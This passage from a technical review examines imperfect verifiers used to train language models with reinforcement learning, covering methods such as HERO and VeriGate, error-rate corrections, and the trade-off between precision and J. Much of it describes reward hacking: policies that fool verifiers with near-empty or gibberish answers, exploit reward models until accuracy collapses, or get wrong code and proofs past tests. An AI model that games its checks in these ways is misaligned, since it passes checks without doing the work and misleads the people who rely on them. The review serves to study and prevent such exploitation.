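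Testing the verifiers against known tricks would not clearly have predicted this. Huang and colleagues later tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on each model. Near-empty answers fooled the fine-tuned verifier more often than the untuned one (29.5% against 23.6%), but gibberish fooled the fine-tuned one less often (10.6% against 20.8%). Both had flaws that a policy could have exploited, but in these runs the policy exploited only one of the verifiers.

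Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning accepted fewer deceptive answers. Two such models, both called xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of deceptive answers of the six main kinds. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier of this type also was not exploited during training.

### Ranking answers within the rule's verdicts

A second model can also influence the reward without being able to overturn a rejection. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use a reward model, which scores each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their method, HERO, confines the scores to narrow ranges. In its tightest setting, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model's score determines only where each answer falls within its range.

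In the marble group, suppose the rule accepts 1/3 and rejects the rest, and the reward model ranks 12/36 above 1/4 and 1/4 above 2/3. With evenly spaced scores, 12/36 gets a reward of 0.05 and an advantage of −0.45, compared with −0.58 under the rule alone. The update still discourages this correct answer, but slightly less.

The reward model has far more influence when the rule rejects every answer in the group. If four rejected answers have rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The narrow range of rewards no longer limits the reward model's influence, and the reward model alone determines which answers are reinforced.

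Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either 2,000 problems whose answers the rule could check easily or 2,000 where the rule had rejected a model's answer. Before this training, the model scored 48.2% on tests with easily checked answers and 47.1% on tests with hard-to-check answers.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone (%) | Rule alone (%) | HERO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
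| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

Training on the hard-to-check problems with the rule alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easily checked tests. HERO avoided that loss, but it beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points on those tests. Its largest gains came from training on problems that the rule already handled well, so much of the benefit may come from ranking answers that received the same verdict from the rule, rather than from recovering correct answers that the rule rejected.

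The separate ranges seem to matter. When Tao and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the rule's verdict and the reward model's score, the best result on the easily checked tests was 58.7%. With such an average, a wrong answer with a high score can receive a higher reward than a correct answer that the rule accepted.

The reward model is also easy to exploit. When it alone supplied the reward on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to under 20%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may still exploit the reward model's biases under HERO. The risk is greatest in groups where the rule rejects every answer.

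### Scoring steps when every answer fails

DAPO discards groups in which every answer fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, keep them and use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In groups with both accepted and rejected answers, training follows the verdicts alone. When the verifier rejects the whole group, VeriGate works as follows:

1. Add each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same answer.
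2. Subtract the average of these sums over every step in the group, and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Use the result as the advantage for all the text in that step.

Suppose one answer has step scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of any later steps gives 1.7 and 0.8 for the first answer and 1.0 and 0.1 for the second. Normalizing these four sums together gives advantages of +1.40, −0.18, +0.18 and −1.40. The two opening steps have equal scores, but the one with the better continuation gets more credit.

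The example also shows a bias. The step that scored 0.8 gets a negative advantage because no step follows it. If scores cannot be negative, a policy may be able to raise its sums by adding steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing from a habit that shifts or scales all the sums in a group equally, but adding steps to only some answers would change the sums unequally.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8% across six tests with VeriGate and 24.8% with verdicts alone. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6% with VeriGate and 42.0% with verdicts alone. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains as about 20% and 12%, but those are averages of relative improvements. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

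The step scores worked much better when they were used only in groups where the verifier had rejected every answer. When Agrawal and colleagues used the product of an answer's step scores as the reward in every group, the smaller model averaged 10.0%. It averaged 26.7% when they used the product only in the fully rejected groups.

But such groups are common. Before training, the smaller model earned no reward on 46% of the MATH problems and 83% of DAPO's. The step scores can therefore determine much of the training, especially on the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. Many correct solutions to DAPO's problems received low step scores. Accuracy stayed close to zero with VeriGate, as with the other methods, on problems that had still earned no reward after one pass through the data.

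### Correcting for an estimated error rate

Cai and colleagues leave the verdicts alone and adjust the update for the verifier's error rates, as Gupta and Joshi describe. One version needs both rates. The standard correction of this kind replaces a reward r with

(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 0 and β is 0.4, each accepted answer gets a reward of 1.67 and each rejected one gets 0. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies random variation when J is small. The trainer also has to apply it after computing the advantages, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

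Another version needs only β. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier. In a test where wrong rejections depended on the answer's format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

An error rate shows how many rejected answers were correct, but not which ones. If a checker rejects every unreduced fraction and these make up 40% of the correct answers, the formula above makes the same adjustment as it would if the checker rejected 40% of correct answers at random. The adjustment raises the credit for an accepted answer such as 1/3 but still gives none to a rejected one such as 12/36.

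The approach failed in a study that used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. These references lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. The version that needs only β did not fix this, even when given the true error rates.

A likely reason is that the errors were concentrated in particular problems. When a problem's reference answer is the model's usual mistake, the verifier accepts that mistake and rejects the correct answer, so J is negative on that problem even if it is positive on average. A correction based on the average cannot reverse the resulting harmful updates, and only rechecking the references helped.

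### Measuring the second stage during training

These methods give the added model different amounts of power. If a second verifier can overturn rejections, its wrong acceptances set a minimum for the whole system's wrong-acceptance rate. Under HERO and VeriGate, the added model cannot rank a rejected answer above an accepted one, but it determines the ranking when the verifier rejects the entire group. In Cai and colleagues' method, fooling the small verifier only distorts an estimated rate, so the method is harder to exploit but also less able to recover a particular correct answer.

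Error rates from fixed data are a poor guide to any of these risks. The 2.0% wrong-acceptance rate given earlier for AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model HERO uses, came from a test in which the wrong answers were artificial corruptions. Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model on answers that three language models had written to hard-to-check problems. A cutoff that rejected about the same share of correct answers as in the earlier test (37.6%) accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones.

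A trainer therefore needs labels for the policy's current answers, especially the recovered ones. In Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR data, the untuned second verifier accounted for about 5% of all acceptances. A random sample of 200 accepted answers would include about nine or ten that it had recovered, of which about three would be wrong. Labelling 200 recovered answers instead would expose about 60 errors and show much sooner whether one kind of error was spreading.

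The share of acceptances that come from the second stage is easy to track. It would rise if a policy started answering with a lone brace, but also if the policy got better at problems whose answers the rule cannot parse. Moya and colleagues' argument implies that the trainer cannot use the verdicts to tell these two cases apart, and so still needs labels.

Huang and colleagues detected the exploit by having GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint. This works only if the policy's tricks don't also fool GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi describe a creative writing study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

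## When fewer wrong acceptances are worth the lost correct answers

Rechecking and auditing recover only some of the correct answers that a strict verifier rejects. A designer still has to decide whether accepting fewer wrong answers is worth losing the rest, and strictness did not give better results in every experiment.

### Two verifiers on hard and easy problems

Suppose a loose verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. J is 0.85 for the loose verifier and 0.595 for the strict one, so a designer who maximizes J will choose the loose one.

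On a problem with a pass rate of 1%, 100 of every 10,000 answers are correct. The loose verifier accepts 95 of these along with 990 wrong answers, so its precision is about 9%. The strict verifier accepts 60 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, for a precision of about 55%.

| Pass rate | Precision, loose verifier | Precision, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 54.8% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 93.0% |
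| 50% | 90.5% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The gap between the two verifiers in the share of accepted answers that are correct shrinks from 46 percentage points at a pass rate of 1% to 9 points at 50%. A verifier that rejects a fraction β of correct answers and accepts a fraction α of wrong ones multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by (1 − β)/α, which is 9.5 for the loose verifier and 120 for the strict one. If the ratio starts at 1 to 99, the loose verifier still accepts about 10 wrong answers for every correct one. If it starts at 1 to 1, the loose verifier accepts 9.5 correct answers for every wrong one, which is enough for most purposes.

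By contrast, the policy needs 58% more attempts to get one correct answer past the strict verifier whatever the pass rate, because 0.95/0.60 is about 1.58.

Whether a more precise verifier speeds up training depends on the pass rate and the group size. If the verifier's errors are random, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers determines training speed. At a pass rate of 1%, that gap in very large groups is 5.7 for the strict verifier and 2.7 for the loose one. In groups of eight, however, the strict verifier accepts no answers in 92% of groups, and its average gap is 1.55, compared with 1.96 for the loose verifier. In groups of 32, the strict verifier is ahead again by about 17%. At pass rates above roughly 15%, the loose verifier trains faster even in very large groups.

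### Drawing answers until one passes

A verifier can also select answers without training anything. The model keeps answering until the verifier accepts, and the user receives the accepted answer. On each draw, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability p(1 − β), where p is the pass rate, and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)α. A rejection only leads to another draw with the same probabilities. The chance that the first accepted answer is correct is therefore

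p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

which is the verifier's precision. Allowing more draws makes it likelier that the user receives an answer, but no likelier that the answer is correct. At a pass rate of 1%, the loose verifier accepts something after about 9 draws on average, and 91% of those answers are wrong. The strict verifier takes about 91 draws, and 45% are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this ceiling at a time when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They had models write short Python programs, used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and used a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, because their accepted programs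 were wrong more often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Accuracy can even fall as the number of draws grows, if the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 50% and half have 1%. With one draw per problem, 76% of the loose verifier's accepted answers are correct, because most of them are to easy problems. With unlimited draws, every hard problem also gets an accepted answer, and only 50% of the accepted answers are correct. For the strict verifier, the share falls from 98% with one draw to 77% with unlimited draws.

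When Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, the best number of draws was often below 10, even though drawing more added no penalty of its own. For a weak model and a high penalty, it was sometimes zero. Accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its expected value is positive. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a correct one, precision must be above 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the strict verifier is barely above that threshold and the loose one is far below it.

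J is a poor guide to this use of a verifier. A verifier that accepts 1% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of only 0.01, even though every answer it accepts is correct. If 1% of draws are correct, it needs about 10,000 draws per accepted answer, which may be acceptable if each draw takes little compute. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that extends this point to verifiers that give scores. According to that result, the accuracy such a verifier can reach depends on how it behaves at cutoffs so strict that it accepts almost no wrong answers.

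Stroebl and colleagues considered wrong rejections a smaller problem than wrong acceptances because the model can try again. The exception they noted is a verifier that rejects every correct answer to a problem, though they were unsure whether this happens in practice. A checker that cannot parse intervals does this when the answer is an interval. They also classed proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, but the Lean kernel bugs of 2026 showed that proof checkers can accept wrong proofs.

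A verifier's precision depends on the model whose answers it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that a larger share of a weak model's accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a stronger model raises the share of answers that are correct from 1% to 50%, but the strict verifier accepts 5% of its wrong answers instead of 0.5%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong still falls from 45% to 8%.

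### Training on leaky tests

The best evidence against using stricter verifiers comes from an experiment on ordinary test suites. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a widely used benchmark. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward by passing the task's original tests, about three per task, and in the other it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, and each setup had five runs of 400 steps, with a group size of eight.

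The original tests accepted some wrong programs. Before training, about 15% of programs that passed them failed the extra tests. During training, the policy that used the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the one that used the extra tests.

The higher reward came with no measurable loss of ability. Zhang tested both policies on 292 other tasks, scored with the extra tests, and the policy trained on the stricter tests was ahead by 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5 points, and the upper bound of 0.75 was well within that limit.

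But training improved both policies by only 2 to 3 points on the MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on the others. The data do not exclude a true loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the total gain. The experiment therefore shows that leaky tests did little damage in absolute terms, but not that the damage was small relative to the gain from training.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% had real bugs (confidence interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of the stricter tests themselves. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or required one of several reasonable conventions, and some programs exceeded time or memory limits. Counting every disagreement as a wrong acceptance would therefore have overestimated the benefit of stricter tests by about a factor of two.

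Rewarding real bugs did not make them more common. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the reinforcement went to programs that failed the extra tests. Yet the share of rewards that went to such programs stayed flat. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 buggy programs were different. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

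Two other models, with 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern of leaked rewards. Zhang trained both for 800 steps and again found no increase in the share of wrongly rewarded programs, although the test on the smaller model would probably have missed a four-point rise. One possible sign of harm was that the first model did 1.6 points worse on held-out tasks with leaky tests after training on the original tests. The second model showed a difference of 1.4 points in the opposite direction, so this may have been chance.

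These results come from small models, short programs and short runs. A larger model has more ways to write a wrong program that passes, and a longer run gives it more time to find one. Larger models might still behave the same way, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Noise that affects a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used MBPP, but with larger models and artificial errors. In their main experiment, they had a fixed probability of reversing every test result for all 16 answers in a group. They then recorded each run's best score on 90 validation problems, measured as the average share of tests passed.

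Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.0% with no groups reversed, and its average stayed within 1.3 points of that at every reversal rate up to 20%. It fell by 2 points at 30%, by 8 at 40% and by 30 at 50%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, reversing 30% of groups made no visible difference.

Reversing verdicts on individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, J was 0.8 in both cases, but reversing individual verdicts lowered the best score of both main models by nearly 4 points. A reversed group moves the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but the other groups counteract this. Errors on individual answers change which answers look better within almost every group.

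Plesner and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to raise precision, even if that means rejecting more correct answers. They base this on two runs in which a language model judged whether each program would pass its tests. The policy reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but peaked at 70.4% early in training with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the smaller one accepted much more wrong code, and the policy trained against it earned higher rewards while writing worse programs.

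These runs show that a lenient judge can do serious harm on the same benchmark where Zhang's leaky tests did almost none. The larger judge was also about 15 points more accurate overall, so selecting by J would also have favoured it, and the runs don't show that precision is a better guide than J. Each judge had only one run.

A further experiment varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the best score of Qwen3 8B in each of the 25 settings.

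| Wrong-rejection rate | 5% wrong acceptances | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 15% | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| 40% | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

Swapping the two rates gives ten pairs of settings to compare. The setting with more wrong rejections did better in six pairs, the one with more wrong acceptances did better in three, and one pair tied. Plesner and colleagues explain why these results support precision more strongly than they might appear to.

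They decided at random, once per group, whether to reject all correct work, and separately whether to accept all wrong work. That leaves three possible effects on the advantages:

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), neither error occurs and the advantages are right.
- With probability αβ, both errors occur. Every verdict is reversed, and so is every advantage.
- Otherwise, exactly one error occurs. The verifier then either rejects everything or accepts everything, so the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing.

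Swapping α and β doesn't change the probabilities that a group's advantages are right, reversed or zero. With error rates of 5% and 50%, for example, the advantages are right in 47.5% of groups, reversed in 2.5% and zero in 50%, in either order. The experiment therefore could not have detected a difference between the two kinds of error. Results for swapped settings differ by up to 2.6 points, which shows how much a single run can vary by chance.

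### Using a verdict as a vote

A verifier with very low precision can still be useful if its verdicts are only part of what decides the reward. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without reference answers. The model answers each problem 64 times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and answers that match it earn a reward. This fails when the most common answer is wrong, because training then makes it even more common.

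To reduce such failures, Liao and colleagues added a verifier that turns each solution into a short program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's answer. Each solution gets one vote, plus extra votes if the two answers match. The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on the AIME competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%.

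According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that this verifier accepted were correct, and discarding the solutions it rejected made results worse. For example, suppose 30 of the 64 solutions give the correct answer and 20 share a wrong one, and the verifier accepts one of the 30 and two of the 20. If only accepted solutions count, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one. If each accepted solution counts three times and the others once, the correct answer wins by 32 votes to 24. When the original vote is closer, the extra weight can also overturn a wrong majority.

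A more precise verifier can take the stronger role of deciding whether an answer is rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the most common answer only after a Lean proof confirms it. The step that translates and proves answers had a precision of 84.5%, and the method matched training with true rewards on three models. In one comparison, it averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, against 35.56% with true rewards. The two methods differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how precise a strict filter must be before it helps.

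### What precision and J each assume

Researchers still disagree over whether to favour precision or J. Gupta and Joshi attribute the advice to maximise J to Rad and colleagues, whose own recommendations are milder. They tell designers to measure J early and warn that wrong acceptances are "especially dangerous".

The argument for J depends on the verifier's errors being random. If they are, the loose verifier rewards any particular wrong answer only 10% of the time and a correct one 95% of the time, so the policy improves even at a pass rate of 1%, where 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

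Now suppose the loose verifier's errors are systematic, and the 10% of wrong answers it accepts are all of one kind, which always passes.

| Type of answer | Average reward, loose verifier | Average reward, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, if errors are random | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Wrong, of a kind that always passes | 1 | 1 |

Wrong answers of this kind now receive more reward than correct ones, so training makes them more common. J is still 0.85 at the start, so it does not reveal the problem. The "python" flaw caused a collapse in this way in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

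The strict verifier does not necessarily solve this problem. If the 0.5% of wrong answers it accepts are also of one kind, they have an even larger advantage over correct answers, whose average reward is only 0.60. The policy samples them less often, though. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight contains such an answer 4% of the time, compared with 57% for the loose verifier. A training step with 64 groups still contains two or three rewarded exploits on average.

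The advice to favour precision in training therefore also depends on the stricter rule removing the flaw or making it too rare for the policy to find during the run. Banning Lean proofs that rely on compiled calculations does this for compiler bugs. Raising a judge's confidence threshold may not, if the judge assigns high confidence to the wrong answers it accepts.

When people use each accepted answer as it stands, precision matters whatever kind of errors the verifier makes. Someone who publishes the first proof that passes, or collects accepted solutions for another model to imitate, gets wrong answers at a rate of one minus precision. Those wrong answers can still do harm even if correct answers pass more often than wrong ones on average.

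### Choosing for a particular case

The choice between a strict and a loose verifier mostly depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Favours the strict verifier | Favours the loose verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable errors | The policy can find them, and the stricter rule removes them | The policy cannot repeat them for reward |
| Pass rate | Low, if groups are large enough to contain accepted answers | High |
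| Length of training | Long enough for the policy to find a rare flaw | Too short to make up for slower learning |
| Cost of more samples | Low | High |
| Later checks | Nobody checks accepted answers | Someone checks them before they matter |

In training, how easily a verifier can be exploited usually matters most, because a collapsed run is worse than a slow one. The exception is a verifier that rejects every correct answer to some problems.

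Suppose a laboratory plans a long training run for a Lean prover on theorems that the model proves in 2% of attempts. The laboratory can use a fast checker that permits compiled calculations and skips the second pass through the kernel, or it can add Comparator and ban those calculations. If the model found an exploit in the fast checker, it could reuse it on any theorem, and people may build on the finished proofs without reading every step.

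The stricter check adds little work here. The ban would have excluded 5.5% of the theorems in the Pokémon project, and Comparator ran out of time on about 6% of requests in the comparison of checkers. If the ban and the timeouts together rejected 12% of correct proofs, spread evenly over the theorems, the policy would need about 14% more attempts. The laboratory can also save time by sending Comparator only the proofs that pass the fast checker. At the speeds given earlier, the fast checker takes about 40 minutes for 1,000 attempts, and running Comparator on the 20 or so that pass would add about 15 minutes.

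So the strict verifier is the better choice, except for theorems whose only practical proofs need long compiled calculations. The laboratory could leave those theorems out of training and have a person review any proofs of them.

Suppose a team wants to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on short Python programming tasks that it solves about half the time. Each task has three tests, and the team could generate a hundred more. This is close to Zhang's experiment, where the extra tests made no measurable difference to ability. The team can reasonably train on the original tests, as long as it measures progress on other tasks with better tests and does not treat the training reward as accuracy.

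Another option is to repair only the worst tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would give wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The worst 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of those rewards, although the extra tests were partly at fault.

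The choice changes if the team releases the model's programs without reviewing them. About one in 10 released programs would be wrong with the loose verifier from the start of this section, and one in 120 with the strict one. The model would need 3.3 attempts per correct program with the strict verifier, instead of 2.1. The team could still train with the original tests and apply the strict ones only before release.

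Larger coding agents that train for longer have more chances to find exploits. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which an attacker allowed repeated attempts got a wrong repair past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This favours stricter tests, but when language models wrote new ones to close the gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the benchmark's own correct repair. Running each new test on a known correct solution before training would easily catch such defects.
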